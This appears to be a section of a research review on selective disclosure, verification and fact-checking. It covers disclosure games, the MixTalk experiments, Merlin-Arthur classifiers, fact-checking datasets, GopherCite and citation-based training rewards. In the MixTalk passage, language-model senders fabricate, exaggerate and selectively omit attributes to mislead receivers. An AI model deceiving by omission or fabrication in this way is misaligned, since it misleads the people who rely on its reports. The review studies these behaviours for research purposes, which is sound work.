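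In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a sender and a receiver both see a first experiment. The sender may then run more and disclose any subset of the outcomes. The receiver learns about an extra experiment only if the sender discloses its outcome, and so cannot tell how many were run. The paper defines a "naive" belief as one that depends on the experiments and their outcomes but not on the sender's strategy. A person who reads a cited trial and stops there holds this kind of belief.

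A verifier who relies on web pages is usually in the position Dye described, since missing counter-evidence might mean that somebody withheld it or that nobody looked for it. A public register that listed every trial when it began would at least show how many trials there were. The guarantee that Kekatos and colleagues propose for a declared set of sources would also help, but only with evidence in that set.

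### Competing provers

A verifier who can't tell what a prover left out might get help from the prover's opponent. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this possibility in 1986. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, the verifier learns the full truth if, in every possible state of the world, some sender wants that state known. No single sender has to be honest. If the drug works, its maker would want people to know, and if it's useless, a rival manufacturer or an insurer would.

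But a rival that wants the truth known must also be able to prove it, and it can't cite 19 negative trials that exist only in the manufacturer's files. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a new result by Kartik and co-authors about two senders who each hold private evidence. Under certain conditions, including that disclosure costs nothing, each sender's cutoff for what to disclose doesn't depend on the other's. In that case, a rival adds its own evidence but doesn't lead the manufacturer to disclose more.

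*Strategic Disclosure* examines a less sophisticated receiver, who averages whatever the two sides show. Each advocate shows an item only if it moves the average of everything disclosed in the direction that advocate wants. Suppose one side holds findings scored 9, 8, 7 and 2 and wants a high average, while the other holds a 6 and a 3 and wants a low one. All six findings average 5.8. The first side drops the 2, the second side shows both of its findings, and the receiver arrives at 6.6. The second side has no more findings to correct the error. A system that gave equal weight to every retrieved passage would be open to the same tactic.

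Instead of presenting evidence, an opponent may also try to show that the other side withheld something relevant. Fluet and Lanzi model this tactic in court in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* and find that, without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. An opponent's value therefore depends on what it can see and what the rules let it do. Debate experiments study a favourable case, because the opponent can quote the same text.

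### A laboratory test

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only k of the salesman's N items. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this model on 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University.

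An urn was red or yellow with equal probability and contained balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were A's and 10 percent were D's, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them, but couldn't alter them. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more for a higher guess, whatever the urn's colour, while the receiver earned more for an accurate one.

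K was 1 or 3, and N was 10, 50 or equal to K, which made six versions of the game. Each student played one version for 30 rounds, keeping the same role as sender or receiver but changing partners. After each round, both players saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender could have shown. Receivers also knew N and K throughout, which is information that a reader of web citations lacks. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, after the students had time to learn.

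Most senders chose strategically. When they had no more balls than they were allowed to show, they withheld about a third of them. When they had 10 or 50, they showed nearly as many as allowed and picked the best ones. Over half of the senders chose as the theory predicts in at least 80 percent of the rounds.

Receivers understood the problem but didn't fully correct for it. After seeing a single A, they guessed 0.82 on average if it was the only ball drawn and 0.64 if the sender had picked it from 50. The first guess is almost exactly right, given the urns' contents. The right second guess would be about 0.50 if every sender showed an A whenever one was available, since nearly every set of 50 balls from either urn contains an A. Some senders were less selective, which made an A more informative. But even allowing for how senders behaved, guesses in the 50-ball version were about 10 percentage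 points too high on average.

Farina and colleagues used the correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' guesses to measure how much the receivers learned. Zero means that the guesses were unrelated to the colour, and one would be a perfect correlation.

| | No spare balls (N = K) | Chosen from 10 | Chosen from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender may show one ball | 0.31 (theory: 0.44) | 0.26 (0.38) | 0.23 (0.06) |
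| Sender may show three balls | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.62 (0.84) | 0.15 (0.22) |

Receivers learned less from three balls that a sender chose from 50 than from one ball that a sender had no choice about showing. Choosing from 10 balls did not have this effect, because a sender with a yellow urn usually can't find three A's among 10 balls. If senders always show their best balls, three A's from 10 imply a 93 percent chance of a red urn, but three A's from 50 imply only a 53 percent chance.

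A rule that an answer must cite at least three sources therefore does little against a prover with enough sources to choose from. In an experiment where senders had 50 balls to choose from, raising the number they could show from one to three didn't significantly change how much receivers learned. Requiring senders to show the maximum would also change almost nothing, since they already do. Farina and colleagues doubt that a direct ban on selection is enforceable, because proving a violation requires evidence of the sender's intent or a pattern across many disclosures.

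When the urn was yellow, some senders avoided misleading receivers by holding back their A's and often showing their worst balls, although this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". They made up 17 percent of senders in the version with three balls chosen from 50, and they help explain why a single ball chosen from 50 was more informative than the theory predicts. There may be fewer such people among those who publish evidence for a living.

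In another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes of something instead of one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one. But the receivers missed this subtler clue and didn't become more suspicious.

### Language models as prover and verifier

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play a similar game called MixTalk. The sender might be a job applicant's agent, a hospital submitting an insurance claim, or someone selling a used car. The sender knows 12 or 24 attributes of the case and writes a message that can state, omit or misstate any of them. The receiver can check half of the attributes with tools, but it pays for each check and can make only a few, at most eight in the larger game. It then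 estimates every attribute, including those the sender didn't mention. The sender pays for each explicit claim and receives a penalty if a reliable check exposes a lie.

Five models from 2025 played both roles against one another, with 90 games for each pairing at each game size. Good senders tended to be poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, was one of the two strongest senders but the second-weakest receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver and a weak sender. In the larger game, all five models left out at least half of the attributes, weighted by importance to the sender.

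To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. With no checks and no cost for making claims, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver instead got the true value of anything the sender disclosed, which amounts to a perfect check on everything the sender says, fabrication largely disappeared. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule, but the sender turned to omission, which the check didn't cover, and revealed only the favourable attributes. This comparison involves only one pair of models, and how strongly others would react is unknown.

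The tournament also measured what receivers assumed about attributes the sender left out. Unravelling requires them to assume the worst. In the smaller game, the models' estimates for omitted attributes were only slightly below the average they would have expected before reading the message. In the larger game, three of the models (Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) assumed almost exactly that average, as if silence carried no information. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sender who pays for each claim has an innocent reason to leave some out. But it means that these senders lost little by omitting attributes.

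### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to use a contest between provers to get guarantees for a program that sorts images or records into two classes and shows which part of the input justified its decision. The verifier, Arthur, sees only a part of the input chosen by one of two provers. Merlin, the helpful prover, picks a small part that should lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana, the hostile one, picks a part that should lead him to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the part, and he may answer "Don't know!"

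Morgana is necessary because Merlin and Arthur could otherwise cheat. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of both. Merlin could show a patch of sea whenever the picture contains a boat and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would soon learn this code and answer correctly every time, although neither patch is evidence of either class and all the information comes from Merlin's choice. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky above a boat, which leads him to say "island". To avoid such errors, he has to stop trusting sea and sky, so Merlin has to show him actual boats and islands.

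Two error rates, ε_c and ε_s, describe how well this works, and researchers can measure both on test data. Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the right class when Merlin chooses, and it is at least 1 − ε_c for each class. Soundness is the probability that Arthur does not give a wrong class when Morgana chooses, and it is at least 1 − ε_s for each class. An answer of "Don't know!" therefore counts as a success for soundness.

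The guarantee concerns precision, which measures how informative the shown part is. To calculate it, take the part that Merlin shows for one input, find all inputs that contain the same part, and count the share that belong to the same class. Averaging over inputs gives Merlin's precision. If the classes are equally common, a precision of 0.5 means that the parts are worthless as evidence, and 1 means that they settle the matter. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

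precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. α, which compares the provers' skill, is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on inputs that contain something she could use. If the classes are the same size, the provers are equally skilled, κ = 1 and both error rates are 5 percent, precision is at least 0.90. The shown part then supplies, on average, at least 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to identify the class.

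κ is the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large when a set of features is spread thinly over many inputs of one class but bunched together in a few inputs of the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures of six different fish and six different fruits. One class has six pictures with a single fish each, plus one picture containing all six fruits. The other has six pictures with a single fruit each, plus one containing all six fish. Arthur treats any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second.

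This works for 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can fool Arthur only with the two crowded ones, so both error rates are one in seven. Yet each fish appears in two pictures, one from each class, so its precision is only 0.5. Arthur does well with worthless evidence because nearly all of the misleading examples are in two pictures, so Morgana has only two chances to use them. Here κ is 6, so the bound guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is correct but useless. With error rates of 5 percent, a κ of 6 would lower the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.71.

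In an experiment with census records, the researchers trained Arthur to "hire" only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When Morgana had no influence on the training, Merlin showed Arthur the education entry for men and the working hours for women. Both entries were genuine, and anyone inspecting them would have seen an innocent reason for the decision. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin either revealed the person's sex despite the penalty or, under a heavier penalty, hid it, and Arthur's accuracy fell to about chance.

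Applying the bound elsewhere is harder. Researchers can measure the error rates, but Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, acknowledge that κ and α can't generally be estimated from data. Their system plays the same game with concepts that a separate program extracts from an image, instead of with pixels, which lets it handle larger and more complex pictures. They treat the theory as motivation and don't calculate the bound in their experiments. Fact-checking would also require a large collection of claims with known answers, each with its full pool of evidence. Morgana would need access to the whole pool, because a hostile prover who sees only the documents the manufacturer released can't expose what the manufacturer withheld.

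The guarantee also depends on provers being defined so that Merlin and Morgana can show only what is present in the input. Morgana can point to the sky above a boat, but she can't add an island behind it. If she could, a low error rate when she shows only genuine parts would give no assurance about forged ones, because Arthur's training taught him only which genuine parts to distrust. Someone who publishes web pages for an automated verifier to find can forge evidence, and experiments with fabricated documents test what happens then.

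## Dataset studies of claims that no document refutes

Many false claims have never been contradicted in writing, so a verifier with access to every document still wouldn't find a refutation, and a prover would have none to withhold. Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers handle such claims and whether the datasets used for automated fact-checking reflect that practice.

The main example is the false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might require killing 500,000 sharks. If this were true, news organisations would probably have reported it. Since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish an article denying it. PolitiFact refuted the claim by identifying the premise behind it, that COVID-19 vaccines use squalene, a substance that comes from sharks. That premise was wrong, so there was no longer any reason to believe the claim. PolitiFact's article then provided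 the missing counter-evidence for anyone who searched for the claim afterwards. A system that checked the claim a week earlier might have found pages confirming that squalene comes from sharks, which looks more like support than refutation.

FEVER contains few false claims that no document refutes, because annotators made its false claims by altering facts from Wikipedia. For example, Wikipedia directly contradicts the claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network.

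### How fact-checkers refute false claims

Glockner and his co-authors took 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes, another American fact-checking site. They read each full fact-check and set aside 25 claims that depended on images, scam websites or impostor messages. For the other 75, they recorded the main way the fact-checkers had refuted the claim.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
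|---|---|---|
| They found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| They showed that the claimant's source or reasoning doesn't support it | 35 | 47% |
| They traced it to a source that isn't credible, such as a satirical article | 14 | 19% |
| They found no trusted evidence for it | 5 | 7% |
| They relied entirely on experts | 1 | 1% |

In 49 cases, or 65 percent, the refutation worked only because the fact-checkers knew what the claimant had relied on. One claim, that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022, came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation doesn't contradict the claim, because it doesn't say that the government won't spy on anyone. It counts against the claim only if the claimant was relying on it. Another claim said that protesters in Holland opposed COVID-19 measures, when they were protesting against gas extraction.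 A report about the gas protesters doesn't rule out a separate COVID-19 protest, so a fact-checker has to establish that the claim and the report are about the same event.

A system that compares only the content of texts can't link the report on gas extraction to the protest in the COVID-19 story unless the story has already been identified as false. Glockner and colleagues conclude that the system needs other information, such as the original post and how the claim spread.

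The wording of a claim doesn't reveal which method will work. No comparable statistics existed for checking the claim that 90 percent of rural women in Morocco are illiterate, even though it sounds like something official statistics could settle. The fact-checkers rejected it because it relied on a decade-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. Even direct contradiction can take a lot of work. An interview transcript is enough to refute the claim that Ron DeSantis was never asked about coronavirus, but refuting the claim that nobody had illegal immigration on their mind until Donald Trump raised it requires counting mentions of the subject before and after he announced his candidacy.

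These percentages are rough, because with 75 claims the sampling error on the 65 percent is about 11 points in either direction, and some claims could go in more than one row of the table. In a pilot, two of the researchers chose the same method for nine claims out of ten. Still, only a very large error would make direct contradiction the usual method.

### Leaked evidence

Systems trained on fact-checked claims manage to refute real misinformation, which is odd if most of it has no direct counter-evidence. Glockner and colleagues suspected that the evidence in the datasets was unrealistic, and set two requirements. Evidence should be sufficient for a person to justify the verdict, and it should be free of leaks, meaning that it contains nothing that became available only after somebody had checked the claim.

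"Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation" (Glockner et al., 2022) surveyed 16 datasets. Six had no real misinformation, because their makers had generated or paraphrased the false claims in ways that ensured counter-evidence existed. The other ten each failed at least one of two requirements, that the evidence be sufficient to refute the claim and that it not be leaked from an existing fact-checking article. Two used the fact-checking article itself as evidence, which is sufficient but leaked. Five avoided leaks but had insufficient evidence, and three failed both requirements.

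One of the five studies collected passages that Snopes had quoted in its articles. Annotators found no stance towards the claim in 45.5 percent of the passages. Most of the passages that did take a stance supported the claim, although most of the claims were false. This is probably because a fact-check links to the claim itself and to similar claims, and then to documents that undermine the claimant's reasoning without mentioning the claim.

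The largest of the three that failed on both counts was MultiFC, whose creators searched Google for claims and kept the results. To find leaked fact-checks, Glockner's team searched those results for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for words such as "hoax". Of 16,244 false or misleading claims, 69.7 percent had at least one leaked result. Leaving out the original fact-check wouldn't have solved this, because other sites repeat the verdict. One leaked result was a Pinterest page about "fake news reports" that the singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group.

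The researchers then read the open web search results for 100 false claims for which the automatic search had found no leak. They found leaks in about a third of them. The results included supporting evidence for 40 of the claims, but only 15 had refuting evidence that didn't come from a fact-check. In 35 of the 40 cases, the supporting page was misinformation. In the other five, the claim had come true later.

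Leaks also affect what a model learns. The team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict PolitiFact's six-point rating from the search results alone, without seeing the claim. On about 2,100 claims that had both leaked and unleaked results, it was right 57.6 percent of the time when given only the leaked results and 25.8 percent when given only the unleaked ones. Much of its apparent fact-checking skill therefore came from recognising traces of a published verdict.

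Using old fact-checks is sensible when an old claim comes back. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew evidence from 13,106 PolitiFact articles, removed the sentences that state the verdict, and rewrote the rest so that each sentence makes sense on its own. Giving models this evidence raised their scores for predicting verdicts by 10 to 20 points. But the evidence includes whatever the journalists discovered by tracing the claim, which nobody has yet done for a new claim.

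### AVeriTeC's questions, dates and labels

*AVeriTeC* is partly a response to these criticisms. One annotator takes a claim from a published fact-check, adds any context it needs, and records who said it and when. A second annotator turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answers each one from a web page, and chooses a verdict. The annotator preferably uses pages that the fact-check links to, and otherwise searches Google for pages published before the claim, but may not cite the fact-check itself. A third annotator, who hasn't seen the fact-check, chooses a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the second and third steps, and if those verdicts differ too, the claim is dropped.

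The questions let annotators record an indirect refutation. An annotator could ask what a claimant relied on, or whether COVID-19 vaccines contain squalene, and the answer would count as evidence even though it isn't about killing sharks. But the dataset doesn't guarantee that anyone traced the claimant's source.

The third annotator checks whether the listed evidence supports the verdict. If the third annotator agrees with the second, the evidence is enough to justify the verdict. Their agreement doesn't show that the evidence is complete, since both may have missed a document that would change their minds.

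The date limit is also approximate. It relies on Google's estimates of when pages appeared. When annotators couldn't date a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. About 6 percent of the answers in the development set (used to tune systems) come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. A real system could also have used those earlier articles, so they are a milder problem than the leaks in MultiFC.

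*AVeriTeC*'s fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. In one example, a politician said in November 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The evidence supports him in showing that emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but it also includes an estimate that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.4 percent in 2018. A support check against only the first two figures would pass the claim.

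### Results from the shared tasks

Researchers have competed on this dataset in shared tasks, where each team runs its system on the same hidden claims. A system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its evidence is similar enough to the annotators'. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that 21 teams took part in 2024, and that the best scored 63 percent against 11 percent for the organisers' baseline. The organisers had given every team a collection of web pages to search, and discovered during the process that for some claims it included fact-checking articles about them. They released a cleaned version afterwards.

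The winner in 2025 scored 33 percent, but the two years' scores aren't comparable. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with newer claims and tighter limits. Teams had to use openly available models on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. The organisers also replaced the old method of scoring evidence, which counted matching words and had almost no correlation with human ratings. A language model now judges how much of the annotators' evidence a system has found. In the leaderboard reprinted in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the organisers' own baseline has the highest score under the old method, 0.50, but only 0.20 under the new one.

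No system in 2025 scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or on conflicting ones. The test set had 17 conflicting claims, 1.7 percent of the total, so the best score on them, 0.06, means that a system got one right. Some teams dropped the two labels because systems that predict "refuted" more often do better on a test where most claims are false.

A more informative result comes from people who read about 200 samples of the evidence the systems had retrieved and chose their own verdicts. Most of these readers belonged to competing teams, but they judged other teams' evidence.

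| Verdict a person reached from the system's evidence | System said supported | System said refuted | System said not enough evidence | System said conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| Refuted | 13% | 77% | 6% | 4% |
| Not enough evidence | 30% | 41% | 24% | 5% |
| Conflicting or cherry-picked | 24% | 65% | 6% | 6% |

The systems usually reached the same verdict as a person who thought the evidence settled the matter. But they still returned "supported" or "refuted" about 70 percent of the time when a person thought the evidence was insufficient, and 88 percent of the time when the evidence conflicted. A user who sees only the verdict can't tell these verdicts from well-founded ones.

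### Reading the evidence when it conflicts or is missing

Those errors could come from poor retrieval or poor reading. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed retrieval from the comparison by giving four openly available models 300 *AVeriTeC* claims, each with the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, was right most often, on 186 claims. But even with all the annotators' evidence, it recognised only 7 of the 45 conflicting claims, and the three larger models recognised one, one and none.

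The larger models lost points mainly by answering "not enough information". For example, one claim named two men jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but called the men "the pair". The smallest model accepted this as support. A 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen answered "not enough information" because the names were missing, which is defensible but doesn't match the dataset's label.

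In a second test, the researchers withheld the annotators' evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The smaller Qwen model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and 63 percent of those verdicts matched the dataset's label. The larger one gave a verdict on 21, and 81 percent matched, perhaps because both models remembered some of the facts or because some of the passages happened to be relevant. Pavlíček and colleagues attribute the larger model's fewer verdicts to a general reluctance to decide rather than a better sense of when evidence is missing.

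They also tried a stricter procedure in which copies of a model propose quotations, a program confirms that each quotation is real, and another copy judges what the quotation establishes. Without the annotators' evidence, this procedure still produced verdicts on 25 to 38 claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The procedure judged this claim refuted based on a genuine quotation that named "a prank website called React 365" as the source of an unrelated story and had only the number 365 in common with the claim.

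These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers ran them in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers had also developed the instructions using the smallest model. The strongest current models may handle conflict and missing evidence better.

Retrieving evidence from more sources can help, but not reliably. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) tested Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on *AVeriTeC* claims. Its accuracy was 27 percent with evidence from PubMed, a database of medical papers, 34 percent with Wikipedia, 44 percent with Google, and 57 percent with all three combined. Two of the other four models gained nothing from combining the sources, and on a set of political claims every model did worse with the combination than with Google alone.

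They also searched for the negation of each claim to find counter-evidence. With Google, this raised accuracy on *AVeriTeC* by one to four points. Better negations might have raised it more. For example, their system turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing, so a page that supports it also supports the original claim.

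### What "not enough information" can mean

A system that finds neither support nor refutation for a claim should label the claim accordingly, but the label doesn't distinguish among at least four possible reasons for that result.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false and nobody has denied it | Sharks and the COVID-19 vaccine, before PolitiFact's article | Tracing where the claim came from |
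| The claim is new | An event from this morning that reporters haven't yet confirmed | Waiting |
| Nobody recorded the facts | Illiteracy among rural women in Morocco | New research, if anything |
| The search was poor | A page exists, but the query didn't find it | Better queries |

Datasets group together claims that go unrefuted for different reasons. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduces Snopes's many ratings to a few labels, and its "unproven" label combines "unfounded" with "research in progress". A reader would probably want to treat an unfounded rumour differently from a question that scientists are still studying.

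Searches often miss evidence that exists. For 20 *AVeriTeC* claims, Akhtar and colleagues found that typing the claim into Google produced complete evidence for six. Adding questions written by a language model raised that to nine, and using the annotators' questions raised it to 16. Only the full set of queries reached 19, and some of those were based on the annotators' answers, which someone checking a new claim would not have.

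How strongly an empty search counts against a claim depends on both the search and the subject. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that the press would report it with 95 percent probability if it were true and never if it were false. If a search finds existing reports 95 percent of the time, an empty result lowers the probability that the claim is true to 9 percent. If the search finds them only 30 percent of the time, an empty result lowers it only to 42 percent. If the press would report the claim only 20 percent of the time when true, as might be the case for a private donation, the probability is still 45 percent after an empty result from the better search. The fact-checkers who rejected five claims for lack of any trusted evidence could be right to do so, but an automated system would need to know these reporting and search probabilities before it could safely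 do the same.

### Newer datasets and the limits of fact-checkers' verdicts

Some newer datasets supply parts of what Glockner's team found missing. *RW-Post* includes the original social media post with each claim, which gives a system the claim's context. Researchers can also use it to test the same model with no evidence, with a fixed set of evidence, and with a web search that filters out leaks. However, its main benchmark excludes 218 "mixture" and "outdated" cases, so the headline scores omit some of the hardest verdicts. *AVerImaTeC*, by Cao, Ding and colleagues, applies the question-and-answer method to 1,297 claims that combine text with images, a type that the original dataset excluded. Six teams submitted systems to the final phase of a contest on it, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026). *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes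 the winning system, in which separate agents write reports on the evidence and address inconsistencies before another agent gives the verdict.

*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) still uses *AVeriTeC*'s 500 development claims as its main benchmark. The latest of them dates from October 2020, so a current model may have been trained on the fact-checks, a problem that filtering search results can't fix. The paper therefore adds a second set of claims from after GPT-4o's training data ends. However, memory alone doesn't seem to be enough to do well on the older set. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o without evidence was right on 53 percent of the development claims, less than the 61 percent it would have scored by answering "refuted" every time. The best system with evidence reached 75 percent.

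That last figure reflects which claims fact-checkers choose. They look for prominent, possibly harmful statements, and Glockner and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct. A system that rejects every claim will score well on such data but would be useless for ordinary statements, most of which are true.

The same selection makes it hard to estimate how often false claims in general lack counter-evidence. Fact-checkers may skip claims that anyone could refute with a quick search, which would make the 65 percent too high. They may also abandon claims they can't resolve, which then never appear in a dataset. Both sites in the sample mostly check claims from English-speaking countries with good public records, so direct refutation may be rarer elsewhere.

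These datasets measure truth only by the verdicts of fact-checkers and annotators. *AVeriTeC* states that its labels relate only to the evidence its annotators recovered. When a second group of annotators repeated the work for 100 claims, agreement on verdicts was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a fact-checker relied on a mistaken document and the annotators followed the same link, a system that reached the correct verdict would be marked wrong. Measuring such errors requires experiments in which researchers know the right answer independently of the documents they supply.

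## Controlled experiments in which supported answers are false

To measure how often supported answers are false, researchers need questions whose answers they know independently of the documents a system reads. DeepMind ran such a test on GopherCite, a language model that backs each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe three steps:

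1. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and fetches the top pages, whatever sites they come from.
2. A model with 280 billion parameters reads the pages and writes up to 64 candidate answers, each followed by a quotation. The software lets it quote only text that appears word for word on the page.
3. A smaller reward model scores the candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

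The reward model was trained on about 33,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. They also marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported it. The model's input includes the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it can't detect a quotation taken out of context.

GopherCite did well on ordinary questions. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80 percent of 115 factual questions and 67 percent of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. When it declined to answer the 30 percent of questions on which its best answer scored lowest, these figures rose to about 90 and 80 percent.

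The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans designed in 2021 to elicit popular misconceptions. They had the same answers rated twice. In one round, raters saw each answer with its quotation and judged whether it was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without the quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

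| | GopherCite | The underlying model without citations |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | 59.3% | not applicable |
| Truthful | 22.4% | 31.0% |
| Informative | 96.9% | 82.2% |
| Truthful and informative | 22.2% | 21.2% |

At least 37 percent of all answers were plausible, supported and untrue, even if every truthful answer was also supported. The chance that a supported answer was true (r in the earlier formula) was therefore at most 0.38. Citations hardly changed the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The model without citations was truthful more often, perhaps because it gave more evasive answers, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful but uninformative.

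When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that includes its slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do that. Raters marked both answers as supported.

A stricter support check would reject the Red Bull answer, because the page supports only the claim that the company's slogan promises wings, not the claim that the drink provides them. Some of the gap between 59.3 and 22.2 percent therefore comes from lenient judgements of support. Menick and colleagues report that comments from the raters showed the raters knew such claims weren't true, and that the training examples had not covered satire, metaphor or fiction.

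They also identify a problem that stricter raters couldn't fix. Probably nobody has published a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model that must quote a source can find support for the slogan but not for the true answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because it could quote an article debunking the myth that people use only 10 percent. Requiring a quotation favors false answers that can be quoted when nobody has written down the true one, as with the sharks and the COVID-19 vaccine.

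The 22.2 percent is weak evidence of how often GopherCite would be wrong in everyday use, because TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen to cause errors. The tested version used the reward model only to choose among 16 candidate answers, while other versions were trained further to raise their reward scores.

Menick and colleagues list other limits of quotation. The quoted web pages may be wrong, and a list of approved sites wouldn't solve this, because even good sources contain errors and no list would cover every topic. A quotation from one study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Some true claims, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", have no short quotation to support them, because a system would have to go through the occupations of every president.

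### Support as a training reward

Since GopherCite, developers have increasingly used programs during training to check whether sources support a model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports, partly with a citation reward. A program extracts the claims from a report and joins the snippets cited for each. A language model then gives each claim 1 point if the snippets fully support it, half a point for partial support and none otherwise. A claim that needs a citation but has none gets no points. The program also checks that the citations refer to snippets the system retrieved. Like Leung and colleagues' citation judges, this reward does not take into account whether the page is accurate.

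*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a similar citation reward, with 60 percent of the weight on support and 40 percent on format. Its judge receives the question, the statement and the snippet, which gives it little basis for assessing the website. The instructions also allow a statement to count as "partially supported" even if a small portion of it contradicts the snippet.

Rewards described as measuring factuality often rely on documents too. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that FActScore, SAFE and similar methods, which check claims against retrieved evidence, are too slow and complex to use unchanged as rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares two rewards. One is based on the share of claims that retrieved evidence verifies, with extra terms for detail and relevance so that the model doesn't learn to write very short answers. The other is given only if the answer contradicts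 no retrieved document, so the model can lose it for a true claim that contradicts a mistaken document but not for a false claim that no retrieved document contradicts.

Other researchers reward agreement with something fixed in advance. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to check claims and rewards it for reaching the dataset's verdict and choosing the same evidence as the annotators. A model that found a better document than the annotators would score lower for including it. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a scientific author cited at a given point in a text. The reward depends only on finding that paper, so the model would receive it even if the author had cited a flawed study. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states truth as its goal and defines the ideal answer by the correct facts it should contain. Nobody can observe that full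 set of facts during training, so it instead uses a reward based on verified knowledge that the original model already expresses.

Some designs check correctness separately from source support. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares answers with reference answers and gives credit for citations only when a statement is correct. It also rewards the model for declining when the documents don't contain the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses artificial questions built from a chain of known facts. It rewards a model for identifying those facts, supporting them with cited pages and connecting them to the final answer, so citing support for unrelated claims earns no reward. Both methods need questions with known answers, which are hard to find for the open-ended reports people ask research assistants to write.

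Rewarding models for citing support can still make their answers better. *MCite-RL* (2026) trained models to answer questions about documents that include images, with and without a reward for citations. The citation reward improved performance on both familiar and new types of material. Without it, citations became only slightly more precise as the models learned to answer. Having to cite evidence may make a model read more carefully, which leads to better answers as long as the documents are accurate.

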